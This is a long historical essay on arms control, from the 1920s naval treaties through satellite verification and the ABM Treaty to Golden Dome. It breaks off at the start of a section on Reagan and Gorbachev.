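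The best case for the treaties is that they stopped a battleship race for about fourteen years and saved a great deal of money. The shift into cruisers only partly weakens this case, because the entire American heavy cruiser allowance was 180,000 tons, less than a third of the 618,000 tons of unfinished capital ships that Hughes had offered to scrap. Japan's naval budget roughly halved by the mid-1920s. Hall adds that the treaties slowed technical change, so a capital ship or cruiser launched in 1937 was not radically different from one finished fifteen years earlier. The treaties also let Britain cede naval supremacy to the United States without a quarrel, and the rivalry between the two countries never returned.

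Dodge (2026) argues in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* that arms control between the wars left the democracies "befuddled and weakened" while their enemies cheated. At sea, this is about half right. Britain and the United States stayed well below their limits for smaller ships until the mid-1930s, so those limits did not hold them back. But before each conference, the British Treasury argued against building ships because the limits might soon fall further. With so few orders, British firms closed or left naval work, until a single combine supplied the navy's heavy guns and armour. The ban on new fortifications in the western Pacific also hurt the American navy more than the Japanese navy.

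Dodge's strongest evidence is Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which Britain and France saw but did not punish. Inspectors had almost unlimited access to Germany for several years, and she accepts that the system failed for lack of will to enforce it. This is a serious warning about enforcement but weaker evidence against negotiated limits, since the victors had imposed Versailles on a defeated country.

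In a 2021 paper for the think tank CSBA, the former Pentagon official Eric Edelman argues that arms limits fail unless the underlying political disputes ease too. This fits Hall's finding that the naval powers reached agreement in 1922 and 1930, when the signatories had no serious conflicts with one another and faced no immediate outside threat, and failed when either condition was missing. But the treaties also affected political relations, improving those between Britain and the United States. In Japan, the inferior ratio gave nationalists a grievance to use against every politician who had accepted it.

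Relations also depended on who was in office. In 1930 Hoover and MacDonald settled a cruiser dispute that their predecessors could not settle in 1927, although American and British needs at sea had hardly changed. In Japan, a change of leadership had the opposite effect. Tomosaburo Kato had given America's much stronger industry as his reason for accepting limits. American industry was still far stronger in 1934, but Kato's opponents now ran the navy. Leadership was not an independent cause, because the depression and the conquest of Manchuria had helped these men gain control, but they were the ones who turned those pressures into a decision to withdraw.

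Kato had failed to put the navy under civilian control, so his policy lasted only while people who agreed with him held the right posts. One of the last was the finance minister, Korekiyo Takahashi, who as prime minister in 1922 had welcomed the Washington treaty. According to The National Interest, he said he would keep opposing larger naval budgets even if Japan left the treaties. Rebel soldiers killed him at home in February 1936.

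## Satellites make rival arsenals countable, 1955–1972

The naval powers of the 1920s had managed without inspectors because foreigners could watch their shipyards. In the 1950s, American officials could not watch Soviet bombers and missiles this way. The weapons stood on bases deep inside a closed country, and foreigners saw little of them outside parades. The United States wanted inspection before it would accept limits, and the Soviet Union regarded inspection as spying. They did not settle this argument during the 1960s, but got around it by limiting only what each could detect from outside the other's territory.

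### Inspection first or limits first

At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower said that no arms agreement could be sound unless inspection covered every part of it. His *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (1955) proposed what became known as Open Skies. The United States and the Soviet Union would give each other complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph their territory from the air, so that neither need fear a surprise attack. Eisenhower admitted that nobody had found a way to make certain that a country had eliminated its nuclear weapons, or to find out what it really spent on arms.

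Nikita Khrushchev, then head of the Soviet Communist Party, turned Eisenhower down at the buffet that evening. *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (Bohlen, 1955) records the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said the flights would only help each side's intelligence service confirm the fragments it already had. He argued that the way to reduce tension was to reduce arms, and that Eisenhower's plan would let arms stay as they were or even increase. Eisenhower told Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that Zhukov would have paid a great many roubles for good aerial photographs during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime.

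Khrushchev had a point, because the United States was already an open society and the Soviet Union would have given away far more than it learned. Photographs can reassure a cautious rival, but an aggressive one can use them to choose targets.

### Three inspections or seven

The same disagreement prevented a complete ban on nuclear tests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces it to a 1958 conference of Western and Soviet-bloc scientists. The scientists concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (equal to a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

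But underground explosions and earthquakes both send seismic waves through the earth, so a monitoring network must identify the cause of a signal as well as detect it, as OTA, a technical advisory office of the US Congress, explained in a later study. The instruments of the time left some events unidentified every year. To settle those cases, the Americans wanted on-site inspections by foreign inspectors.

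In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963), Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, explained that he had asked for one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists estimated that there were no more than 60 such events a year, which would mean 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were many more, so the United States had been asking for up to 20 inspections. The Soviets offered two or three. Dean replied that this really meant one, because the Americans would never dare use their last inspection, and after the first there would be a great debate over whether to use another.

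By the spring of 1963 the Americans had reduced their demand to seven inspections a year, and the Soviets were offering three. The difference mattered more than it may seem. Suppose that 60 seismic events went unidentified in a year, some of them secret tests, and that inspectors chose events at random and always recognised a test when they visited one.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single test | Chance of catching at least one of five tests |
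|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 23% |
| 7 | 12% | 47% |
| 12 | 20% | 69% |

In practice, inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious events, which would have improved their odds of catching a test, but they might also have failed to find proof. Under any of these quotas, a single test would probably have gone uncaught. A series of five would have been about twice as risky under the American quota as under the Soviet one.

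Still, seismology could not determine the right number. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls both figures political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The American ratio of one in five was a choice, and President John F. Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections or even five. Some of the American doubt also came from new data that had suggested, wrongly, that the 1958 experts greatly understated the difficulty of telling tests from earthquakes.

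In January 1963 Khrushchev wrote that inspection "is not necessary" and that he was offering two or three visits only for the sake of agreement, according to the note printed with Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). His number was therefore not based on a calculation of odds. He also believed that Dean had already said two to four would be enough, which Dean denied. In April, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that the gap between three and seven reflected "two different lines of reasoning". Their letter, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), describes a further impasse, in which Khrushchev wanted to fix the number before the procedures and they wanted to fix the procedures first.

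Kennedy had offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying while inspectors travelled to a site, but this did not address Khrushchev's main worry. He wrote in his memoirs that if the Soviet Union had let inspectors in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections. The treaty ended fallout from the three countries' tests, but it did little to slow the arms race. Burr and Montford conclude that it helped both superpowers keep developing weapons by making underground testing routine.

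### The bomber gap

Before the United States had good photographs, Soviet secrecy helped Khrushchev look strong. At an air display in 1955, the Soviet air force apparently flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations. Western observers thought they had seen at least 20. Since some aircraft in any force are always under repair, this implied a total of up to 40, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*.

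American analysts had earlier expected the Soviet Union to have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. In March 1956 the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* forecast 400 Bison jets and 300 Bear turboprops for that date, though it estimated that the Soviet Union then had only about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears. The analysts admitted that their evidence was incomplete and "sometimes even fragmentary", so they had relied partly on their judgment of what Soviet leaders would think they needed. They expected these leaders to depend mainly on aircraft and build a great many.

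The U-2, an American spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, began photographing the Soviet Union that summer. Its photographs showed no Bisons at any of nine long-range bomber bases, which was hard to reconcile with a crash programme. The Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* points out that this did not prove the Soviet Union had stopped building them. The White House used the photographs to refuse the US Air Force's requests for more B-52 bombers, according to an account of the U-2 programme that the C and E Museum reproduces. It could not explain its reasons in public without exposing the flights, so the controversy went on. The CIA issued new Bison figures in November 1956 without revealing their source.

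By 1958 the estimates were close to accurate. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service, under a third of the 1956 forecast. Its leaders had decided to concentrate on missiles.

### The missile gap

American analysts then made much the same error about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet soil, and the consequences looked worse. A *National Intelligence Estimate* that the State Department later published described a possible Soviet programme that by mid-1961 could severely damage most American bomber bases in its first salvo.

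U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended when Soviet air defences shot down one of the planes on 1 May 1960. Their replacement was Corona, a secret satellite programme that Eisenhower had approved in 1958. According to *CORONA*, published by the NRO, the American agency that runs spy satellites, the first twelve missions failed, and the thirteenth worked but carried no film. The next, launched on 18 August 1960, photographed 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, about a fifth of the country and more than all the U-2 flights together had covered.

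Corona satellites took pictures on ordinary film and dropped it to earth in a capsule. An aircraft caught the capsule in mid-air over the Pacific as it descended by parachute. If the plane missed, the capsule floated until a ship could collect it. UCSB's *America's First Satellite Surveillance* describes a salt plug that dissolved after two days and sank the capsule, so that nobody else could recover the film. The earliest pictures had a resolution of about 40 feet, enough to show a launch complex but not the details of a missile. Later cameras improved this to between five and seven feet.

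Analysts recognised missile bases by comparing them with the Soviet test ranges, where the launch pads had a similar layout. By September 1961 they believed they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and this coverage greatly changed their estimates.

| When made | Estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers ready in 1961 |
|---|---|
| 1960, US Air Force | 200 |
| 1960, CIA | 150 |
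| 1960, US Army and Navy | 50 |
| June 1961, joint estimate | 50–100 |
| September 1961, joint estimate | 10–25 |

The 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the last figure comes from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The air force dissented from the September figure and estimated about 50. Its intelligence chief expected about 250 by mid-1963, while the other agencies forecast 75 to 125. By October 1963 the Soviet Union had 105 to 120, according to a later estimate published by the State Department.

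The new evidence confirmed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe. It also showed that most or all of these missiles used fixed sites, not mobile units as previously believed. Khrushchev therefore had the missiles to back his threats against Europe, even though his boasts about intercontinental missiles were largely empty.

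### Counting becomes law

In May 1972 the two governments signed the ABM Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and an Interim Agreement, which froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years. Both texts rely on "national technical means", a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors, which check an agreement from outside the other's territory. They contain the same three rules:

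- Each side would use its national technical means in keeping with international law.
- Neither would interfere with the other's. Shooting down or blinding a satellite that was checking the agreements would therefore break them.
- Neither would deliberately conceal things in ways that impeded this checking, although neither had to change its existing construction practices. A country that already assembled submarines under a roof could go on doing so.

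Neither text mentions satellites. The American government did not publicly admit using them for photography until 1978, and it kept Corona secret until 1995.

By 1972, seventeen years after Khrushchev rejected Open Skies, his successors had accepted something close to half of it, without having to hand over blueprints or admit foreigners. The Soviet Union had flown its own photographic satellites since 1962, so the rules protected both sides. It also had much less weakness to hide than in 1955. Eric Edelman writes in his CSBA paper that Soviet objections to on-site inspections gave way to reliance on national technical means. The Soviet Union kept objecting to such inspections until the 1980s, when it admitted inspectors.

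The Interim Agreement froze launchers rather than missiles, partly because satellites could count launchers more easily. An army can store a spare missile in a shed, but an ICBM silo is a large hole with a heavy lid, roads and fences, and it takes many months to build, so satellites would pass over it repeatedly before it was ready. Missile submarines took even longer to build, in a few known shipyards, and each had a fixed number of launch tubes. The freeze left the United States with 1,054 ICBM launchers and the Soviet Union with about 1,600, and set ceilings of 710 and 950 submarine tubes. The two sides also agreed not to enlarge a silo by more than 10 to 15 per cent, which made it harder to install a much bigger missile.

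### What a photograph could not show

Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, the bombs a country had in storage, or see what its laboratories were designing. The analysts of 1956 had refused to give a specific figure for the Soviet nuclear stockpile because they had too little evidence, and overhead photographs added little. Even a visible site could be ambiguous. In 1961 the new evidence on the medium-range sites did not establish which were fully operational or which of two similar missiles each would fire.

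Photographs were even less useful for predicting what the Soviet Union would do next. In March 1963 American analysts saw no sign that it was trying to match the United States in intercontinental weapons, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963). By 1972 the Soviet Union had about 50 percent more ICBM launchers than the United States. After predicting too many Soviet weapons in the 1950s, analysts had predicted too few in the 1960s, despite having far better photographs. Jervis's warning that even perfect inspection cannot reveal a rival's future aims also applies to photography.

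Transparency did not end the arms race in the 1960s. Photographs had disproved the bomber gap, sparing the United States a build-up against aircraft that did not exist. But the American government knew by September 1961 that it was far ahead in ICBMs, and it kept building until it had 1,054 launchers in 1967. The Soviet Union went from perhaps 25 launchers to about 1,600 in eleven years. Its leaders were responding to a real gap, so better information gave them no reason to stop. In Richardson's terms, photography corrects one side's figure for the other's weapons, but it does not change how strongly each side reacts to that figure or what the two are quarrelling about.

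Satellites made it possible to limit weapons without trusting the other side's word. The CIA credits Corona and its successors with making the Soviet–American arms agreements possible. That credit is fair, since neither government would have signed without a way to check compliance, and the Soviet Union would not admit inspectors. But Corona first worked in 1960, twelve years before the agreements of 1972. Daley's point about AI, that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists, also applies to that period.

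Even then, the race continued in warheads, which the agreements did not count. In 1970 the United States had begun deploying MIRVs, which put several warheads on one missile, each aimed at its own target. A silo counted as one launcher whether its missile carried one warhead or three. The negotiators left MIRVs out partly because limits on them would have been hard to check, and partly because the Americans were ahead and did not want to give up their lead. The Soviet Union deployed its own in the mid-1970s, and both countries added thousands of warheads while the number of silos stayed frozen.

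## The ABM Treaty limits missile defences, 1967–2002

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to leave almost all of their territory undefended against each other's missiles. American officials had come to believe that systems for shooting down incoming warheads would push both countries into building more offensive missiles. The treaty kept these defences small for thirty years, but both countries still added thousands of warheads.

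### How a defence can feed an arms race

A nuclear power deters attack by keeping enough weapons to retaliate after an enemy strikes first. Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, called this ability an "assured-destruction capability". In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), McNamara estimated that it would take 400 nuclear weapons to destroy a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The United States kept more than 2,200 on alert that year.

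When one country builds a missile defence, fewer of its rival's warheads would get through in a retaliatory strike. The rival therefore adds warheads until enough would get through again, and both countries have spent money without becoming safer.

Suppose a country has 400 warheads that would survive a first strike. Its rival builds 100 interceptors, each with a 0.7 probability of stopping one warhead. The interceptors stop 70 warheads on average, so 330 arrive. If the first country adds 70 more surviving warheads, 400 arrive again, because the rival has no interceptors left. The rival spends less than the first country only if an interceptor costs less than 70 per cent as much as an extra surviving warhead.

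If each warhead travels with one decoy that looks exactly like it, half the interceptors are wasted, and the attacker needs 35 extra warheads instead of 70. An attacker that can put three warheads on a missile instead of one can add all 70 by converting 35 missiles.

Uncertainty about how well interceptors work makes the attacker's response larger. A cautious planner with 400 warheads who fears that 100 interceptors might work 90 per cent of the time will add 90 warheads. If the interceptors actually work half the time, they stop 50 warheads and 440 arrive. The defender is then worse off than without the defence, when 400 would have arrived.

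A defence can also look like preparation for an attack. The same 100 interceptors would stop only 7 per cent of 1,000 warheads. But if their owner struck first and destroyed all but 100 of those warheads, the interceptors would stop 70 per cent of the rest.

### McNamara against the Joint Chiefs

By the end of 1966 the Soviet Union was building an ABM system around Moscow and deploying ICBMs faster than American analysts had forecast the year before, according to the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the American armed services, wanted to defend 25 cities with a system called Nike-X, at a cost of $10 billion over ten years. On 6 December they debated the plan with McNamara in front of President Lyndon Johnson in Texas, according to the State Department's *Draft Notes of Meeting* (1966).

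McNamara estimated that if the United States built the system and the Soviet Union did nothing, an American first strike would kill 70 million Soviet citizens, and the retaliation would kill only 15 million Americans. He said Soviet leaders could not accept this and would add weapons until they could again kill about 80 million Americans. The United States would then have to expand its own forces. After two decades, each country would have spent $30–40 billion and would be no better off.

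General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that nobody could confidently predict the Soviet response. He argued that building more missiles would divert Soviet resources from other uses, and that Soviet planners could never be sure which warheads would get through. He thought Nike-X might save 30 to 50 million lives. Johnson asked whether the United States would be better off if the Soviet Union did not react. McNamara agreed that it would, but called the absence of a Soviet reaction "inconceivable".

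The two men made different forecasts, and the best evidence for McNamara's was that the United States had answered Soviet defences with new missiles designed to penetrate them. McNamara admitted that this had been an overreaction. Later in the meeting the air force chief, General John McConnell, argued for another new missile, saying that $2.5 million spent on offence could make the Soviet Union spend $80 million on defence. McNamara pointed out that he was using the same argument against ABMs.

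His deputy, Cyrus Vance, added that if the government defended 25 cities, other cities would demand protection, Congress would give in, and the cost would reach $20 billion.

McNamara knew it would be hard to explain to voters why their government would not protect them when the Soviet government was trying to protect its own people. As a fallback, he offered a small system, later named Sentinel, that could stop an accidental launch or a future Chinese attack. He announced it on 18 September 1967 in the same speech that explained why defences were a mistake. According to the University of Toronto's *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release*, he said a large American system would strongly motivate the Soviet Union to cancel it out with more missiles, which he called the "action-reaction phenomenon". Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, opposed a large system but told Time that he supported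 the small one because it might lead to negotiations.

### Kosygin's objection

McNamara had already made his argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), this was the first time the United States had argued to Soviet leaders for limiting missile defence. The National Security Archive (2021) describes McNamara making the case over lunch to a "bemused" Kosygin.

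Kosygin answered that offensive weapons were the real cause of tension. Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, a summary of the talks, adds that he was "shocked" by an earlier speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. Kosygin would discuss offensive and defensive weapons only together, and he saw little prospect of agreement while the United States was fighting in Vietnam.

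Kosygin seems to have understood the argument already. He had discussed ABMs with British ministers in London four months earlier, and the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) contains an American official's notes on the British record. According to the notes, Kosygin asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way", but also said he "fully understood" that one side's defences stimulated the other to build more offensive weapons. He said he did not want to build ABMs because they cost so much, but he objected to limiting defences alone because the money saved would go into offensive weapons.

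This objection was reasonable, and McNamara largely accepted it. He told Kosygin at Glassboro that the United States wanted to limit both offensive and defensive weapons. The two governments were therefore closer in their reasoning than the conversation at lunch suggests. But Kosygin lacked a reason to negotiate with Johnson in the middle of the Vietnam War, and perhaps also lacked agreement among his colleagues.

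### Scientists in Moscow

Soviet scientists were also reconsidering missile defences. In December 1967 they met American scientists in Moscow for three days under the auspices of Pugwash, an international movement of scholars concerned with nuclear weapons. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967) is the American record of the meeting. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group, recalled that Jack Ruina, an American engineer, had proposed banning missile defences in 1964. He said the Soviet scientists had not thought the idea worth analysing at the time, because memories of the Second World War were too vivid for them to tell their public that it should go undefended.

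Millionshchikov was now willing to discuss how to keep defences thin, but he thought the Americans had changed their position by agreeing to discuss offensive weapons at the same time. Other Soviet scientists were still doubtful. Aleksandr Shchukin said that a defence thin enough not to upset the balance would be like a cobweb and stop nothing. He also disputed the claim by George Rathjens, an American arms expert, that the United States had developed multiple warheads in response to Soviet ABMs.

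Two participants in the meetings soon took official roles: Shchukin joined the Soviet delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), and Henry Kissinger became President Richard Nixon's national security adviser. The meetings probably helped the two governments use the same terms for the same problems. But the Soviet government had its own reasons to negotiate, and nobody knows how much the scientists contributed.

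The governments were about to announce formal talks in August 1968 when Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia. SALT did not begin until November 1969.

### The Senate nearly stops Safeguard

By then American opinion had turned against missile defence. The army had planned Sentinel sites near Boston, Chicago and other cities, and residents did not want nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. Hubert Humphrey, who had just lost the presidential election to Nixon, said in a February 1969 speech that the country needed the money to address poverty and decaying cities, according to the speech's press release (Humphrey 1969).

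Physicists doubted that the system would work. Its long-range interceptor, Spartan, would meet warheads in space, where there is no air to slow light decoys more than heavy warheads. Radar could tell them apart only after they entered the atmosphere and the decoys began to slow. Time's *The ABM* explained that an attacker could also release metallic balloons and clouds of metal strips. Hans Bethe, a Nobel prizewinner, told a Senate subcommittee that the components were well designed. He supported using the short-range interceptor, Sprint, to defend missile silos, but he did not believe that Spartan could protect cities.

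Supporters of missile defence replied that even a flawed defence would make an attack harder to plan. Donald Brennan, a former president of the Hudson Institute research centre, also disputed that offence was cheaper than defence. If he was right, McNamara's argument failed, because a defender who can add interceptors more cheaply than the attacker can add warheads will eventually win the race.

In March 1969 Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used much of the same equipment mainly to protect missile silos. By McNamara's logic this was an improvement, because defending silos protects a country's own ability to retaliate, while defending cities weakens its rival's. But Soviet planners could not rule out that the United States would later extend Safeguard to its cities. In August the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew voted to defeat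 it.

Safeguard had narrowly survived, which gave Nixon something to trade. Both governments were willing to give up defences that they had reason to doubt they could use. The Moscow system had only 64 interceptors and would have struggled against a large attack, while the United States was ahead in radar and computing. Soviet leaders could see that an open race in defences would be expensive and that they might lose it, and American leaders knew that Congress might not pay for one.

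### What the 1972 treaty allowed

The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1972), which Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow, banned any defence of a whole country. Its main rules were these:

- Each country could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos. Each area could have no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors.
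- Neither could develop, test or deploy ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.
- Launchers could not fire more than one interceptor at a time or reload rapidly.
- New radars for early warning of missile attack had to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward.
- A joint commission would handle questions about compliance.
- The treaty had no end date, but either country could leave with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests.

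The radar rule guarded against breakout. A country can build interceptors quickly and hide them in sheds, but a large radar takes years to build and satellites can see it. Without radars covering its interior, a country could not turn hidden interceptors into a national defence before its rival noticed.

A 1974 protocol reduced the number of defended areas allowed to each country from two to one, largely because neither had built a second, according to Wikipedia's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, and the United States kept its defence of missile silos in North Dakota. The North Dakota site became fully operational in October 1975. Congress almost immediately voted to close it, and the army shut it down in 1976.

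Kosygin had asked for limits on offence and defence together. The Soviet Union nominally got both through the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement on launchers, but only the limit on defence was strict.

### Did Moscow accept its own vulnerability?

Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty, came to think that the Soviet Union had not accepted McNamara's view, though many Americans believed it had. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of his biography, recounts his 1976 argument that Soviet leaders did not regard nuclear war as unthinkable. He pointed to their elaborate civil defence and to missiles that could destroy American ICBMs and so limit the damage from retaliation. On this reading, Moscow signed the treaty only to stop a superior American system.

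The two readings partly agree. If Soviet leaders wanted to stop American defences, they presumably feared that such defences would weaken Soviet retaliation, which was half of McNamara's case. The readings differ on the other half, whether Soviet leaders were content to leave their own cities exposed. The leaders kept and later modernised the Moscow system and spent heavily on shelters and on defences against bombers, which suggests that they were not. Still, they left the rest of the country open to missiles, which was all the treaty required.

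### Warheads multiply behind the treaty

The limits on defence held, but the race in offensive weapons sped up. Estimates of strategic warheads, meaning those on long-range missiles and bombers, vary by a thousand or more, but in round numbers they grew as follows:

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 1980 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| 1990 | 12,000 | 11,000 |

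Most of the growth came from MIRVs. The United States put about ten warheads on each of 496 Poseidon submarine missiles, nearly 5,000 in all, without adding a launcher. The Soviet Union put up to ten on each of its 308 largest ICBMs.

Rathjens had told the Moscow meeting that multiple warheads (MIRVs) were America's answer to Soviet ABMs. The programme outlasted the treaty's limits on ABMs because both countries found another use for MIRVs, which was to destroy the other side's missiles in their silos. This threatened each side's ability to retaliate, as ABMs had. An attacker might need two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, it would have to fire 2,000 missiles to destroy 1,000, using up its own force faster than its enemy's. With ten per missile, it would need only 200. James Schlesinger, the American defense secretary from 1973 to 1975, worried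 that larger Soviet missiles would one day make American silos easy targets, according to the OSD Historical Office.

The treaty's preamble predicted that limits on defences would be "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms", but the race continued for the next eighteen years. The treaty's defenders can say that arsenals would have grown even larger without it, which is plausible but impossible to test directly. The closest evidence is that Moscow's defences, though small, led Britain to spend about £1 billion in the 1970s on Chevaline, a project to help its few submarine missiles get past them.

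### "When we cut, they build"

Critics go further and argue that American restraint achieved nothing. *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever matched American restraint. It quotes Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, who said of Soviet spending in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". American defence spending fell by 38 per cent in real terms between 1968 and 1978, while the Soviet Union greatly enlarged its nuclear forces. The paper also cites a 1995 Pentagon study, which concluded that the number of Soviet weapons depended mainly on the needs of the defence industry, whose managers wanted steady production.

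The spending figures are weak evidence. In 1968 the United States had half a million troops in Vietnam, so much of the fall in US spending came from leaving that war. During the same decade it more than doubled its strategic warheads and deployed MIRVs several years before the Soviet Union did. Soviet planners would have struggled to see this as restraint. The United States did hold back in missile defence, and there the Soviet Union stayed within the agreed number of interceptors.

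But the critics are right about the larger claim. A government that expects its rival to stop building because it has stopped is assuming that only Richardson's reaction term matters. The Soviet industrial interests described in the 1995 study would belong in his grievance term, which pushes a country to build regardless of what its rival does. An official history of the competition, which Trachtenberg and colleagues also quote, found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and rejected every sweeping explanation, including both action–reaction cycles and inexorable Soviet designs. The two governments matched each other's restraint in a weapon when both had signed a precise limit on it, but that restraint did not spread to weapons they had left out.

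### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory, so it broke the treaty's rule on early-warning radars. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union dismantled it.

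The radar filled a gap in the warning network, and the Soviet military had apparently chosen the site because building on the remote northern coast would have cost much more. One radar could not have supported a national defence, but it still did damage by giving Americans who distrusted the treaty a clear case of cheating, followed by six years of denial. Detection worked as the negotiators had intended, since satellites found the radar before it was finished, but the joint commission could not make the Soviet Union admit the radar's purpose.

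The violation came to light as President Ronald Reagan was proposing a missile defence based partly in space, and his proposal strained the treaty from the American side. In *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*, Bethe, Garwin and colleagues (1984) warned that his plan would set off a major expansion of the arms race.

### The United States withdraws

President George W. Bush gave Russia notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would leave the treaty. It withdrew six months later, and within days builders broke ground in Alaska on a missile-defence site that the treaty had banned, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Bush argued that the Cold War was over and that the danger now came from terrorists and from states such as North Korea, which might not be deterred by retaliation.

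The US withdrawal did not at first set off the new arms race that the treaty's supporters had predicted. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, called the withdrawal a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russian security. Three weeks before the withdrawal took effect, he and Bush signed a treaty to cut their countries' deployed strategic warheads by about two-thirds. Russia did declare that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. Both countries had ratified START II, but it had never entered into force. Russia's total number of deployed warheads kept falling for more than a decade.

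Russia responded later, with new kinds of weapon. In 2018 Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a nuclear-armed underwater drone and a manoeuvring glide vehicle, and blamed the American withdrawal for them. Robert Soofer, a Pentagon official quoted by Trachtenberg and colleagues, called such explanations false and said that Russia meant them to influence American allies and Congress. Russia had reasons to exaggerate, but a slow underwater drone has little advantage over an ordinary missile unless its owner is worried about missile defences, so Putin's explanation was probably at least partly true.

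China had more to fear than Russia from a small defence. The United States eventually deployed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. If operators fired four at each incoming warhead, they could engage eleven. That is less than 1 per cent of Russia's deployed strategic warheads, but more than half of the twenty or so Chinese missiles that could reach most of the United States in 2002. China has since built hundreds of new silos and put multiple warheads on some missiles, and the Pentagon estimated that it had just over 600 warheads in 2024. Missile defence is one likely reason for this build-up, but it cannot be the only one, because China's arsenal began growing fastest almost twenty years after the US withdrawal from the treaty, when China's wealth, ambitions and relations with the United States had all changed.

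### Golden Dome

Until 2025, American governments said that their national missile defence was meant to stop small attacks and that they would deter Russia and China by threatening retaliation. That January, President Donald Trump ordered a defence against missiles from major powers as well as from smaller states. In May he put the cost of the project, by then called Golden Dome, at $175 billion and said it would be working before he left office. The plan includes interceptors in space, which the ABM Treaty would have forbidden.

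Interceptors in low orbit circle the earth, so at any moment most are too far away to reach a given missile, and a defender must buy many to have one in the right place. In May 2025 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that space-based interceptors able to stop one or two ICBMs from a country like North Korea would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over twenty years. Those figures already include a saving of 30 to 40 per cent from cheaper rockets. An attacker could still overwhelm the system by launching a few more missiles from the same place at the same time, for a small fraction of the price. The same month, Russia and China jointly called Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence that would include such interceptors, "deeply destabilizing".

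## How Gorbachev and Reagan revised their views of each other, 1983–1991

In 1983, eleven years after the ABM Treaty, the superpowers were still adding warheads, and their relations were the worst in two decades. In March President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". Two weeks later he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his plan for a missile defence based partly in space. By the end of 1991 the two governments had destroyed a whole class of missiles, signed a treaty to cut their long-range warheads and begun withdrawing most of their short-range ones. Soviet economic trouble was a major cause. But each side's beliefs about the other also changed a great deal, and the people involved left unusually good records of when they changed their minds.

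### The autumn of 1983

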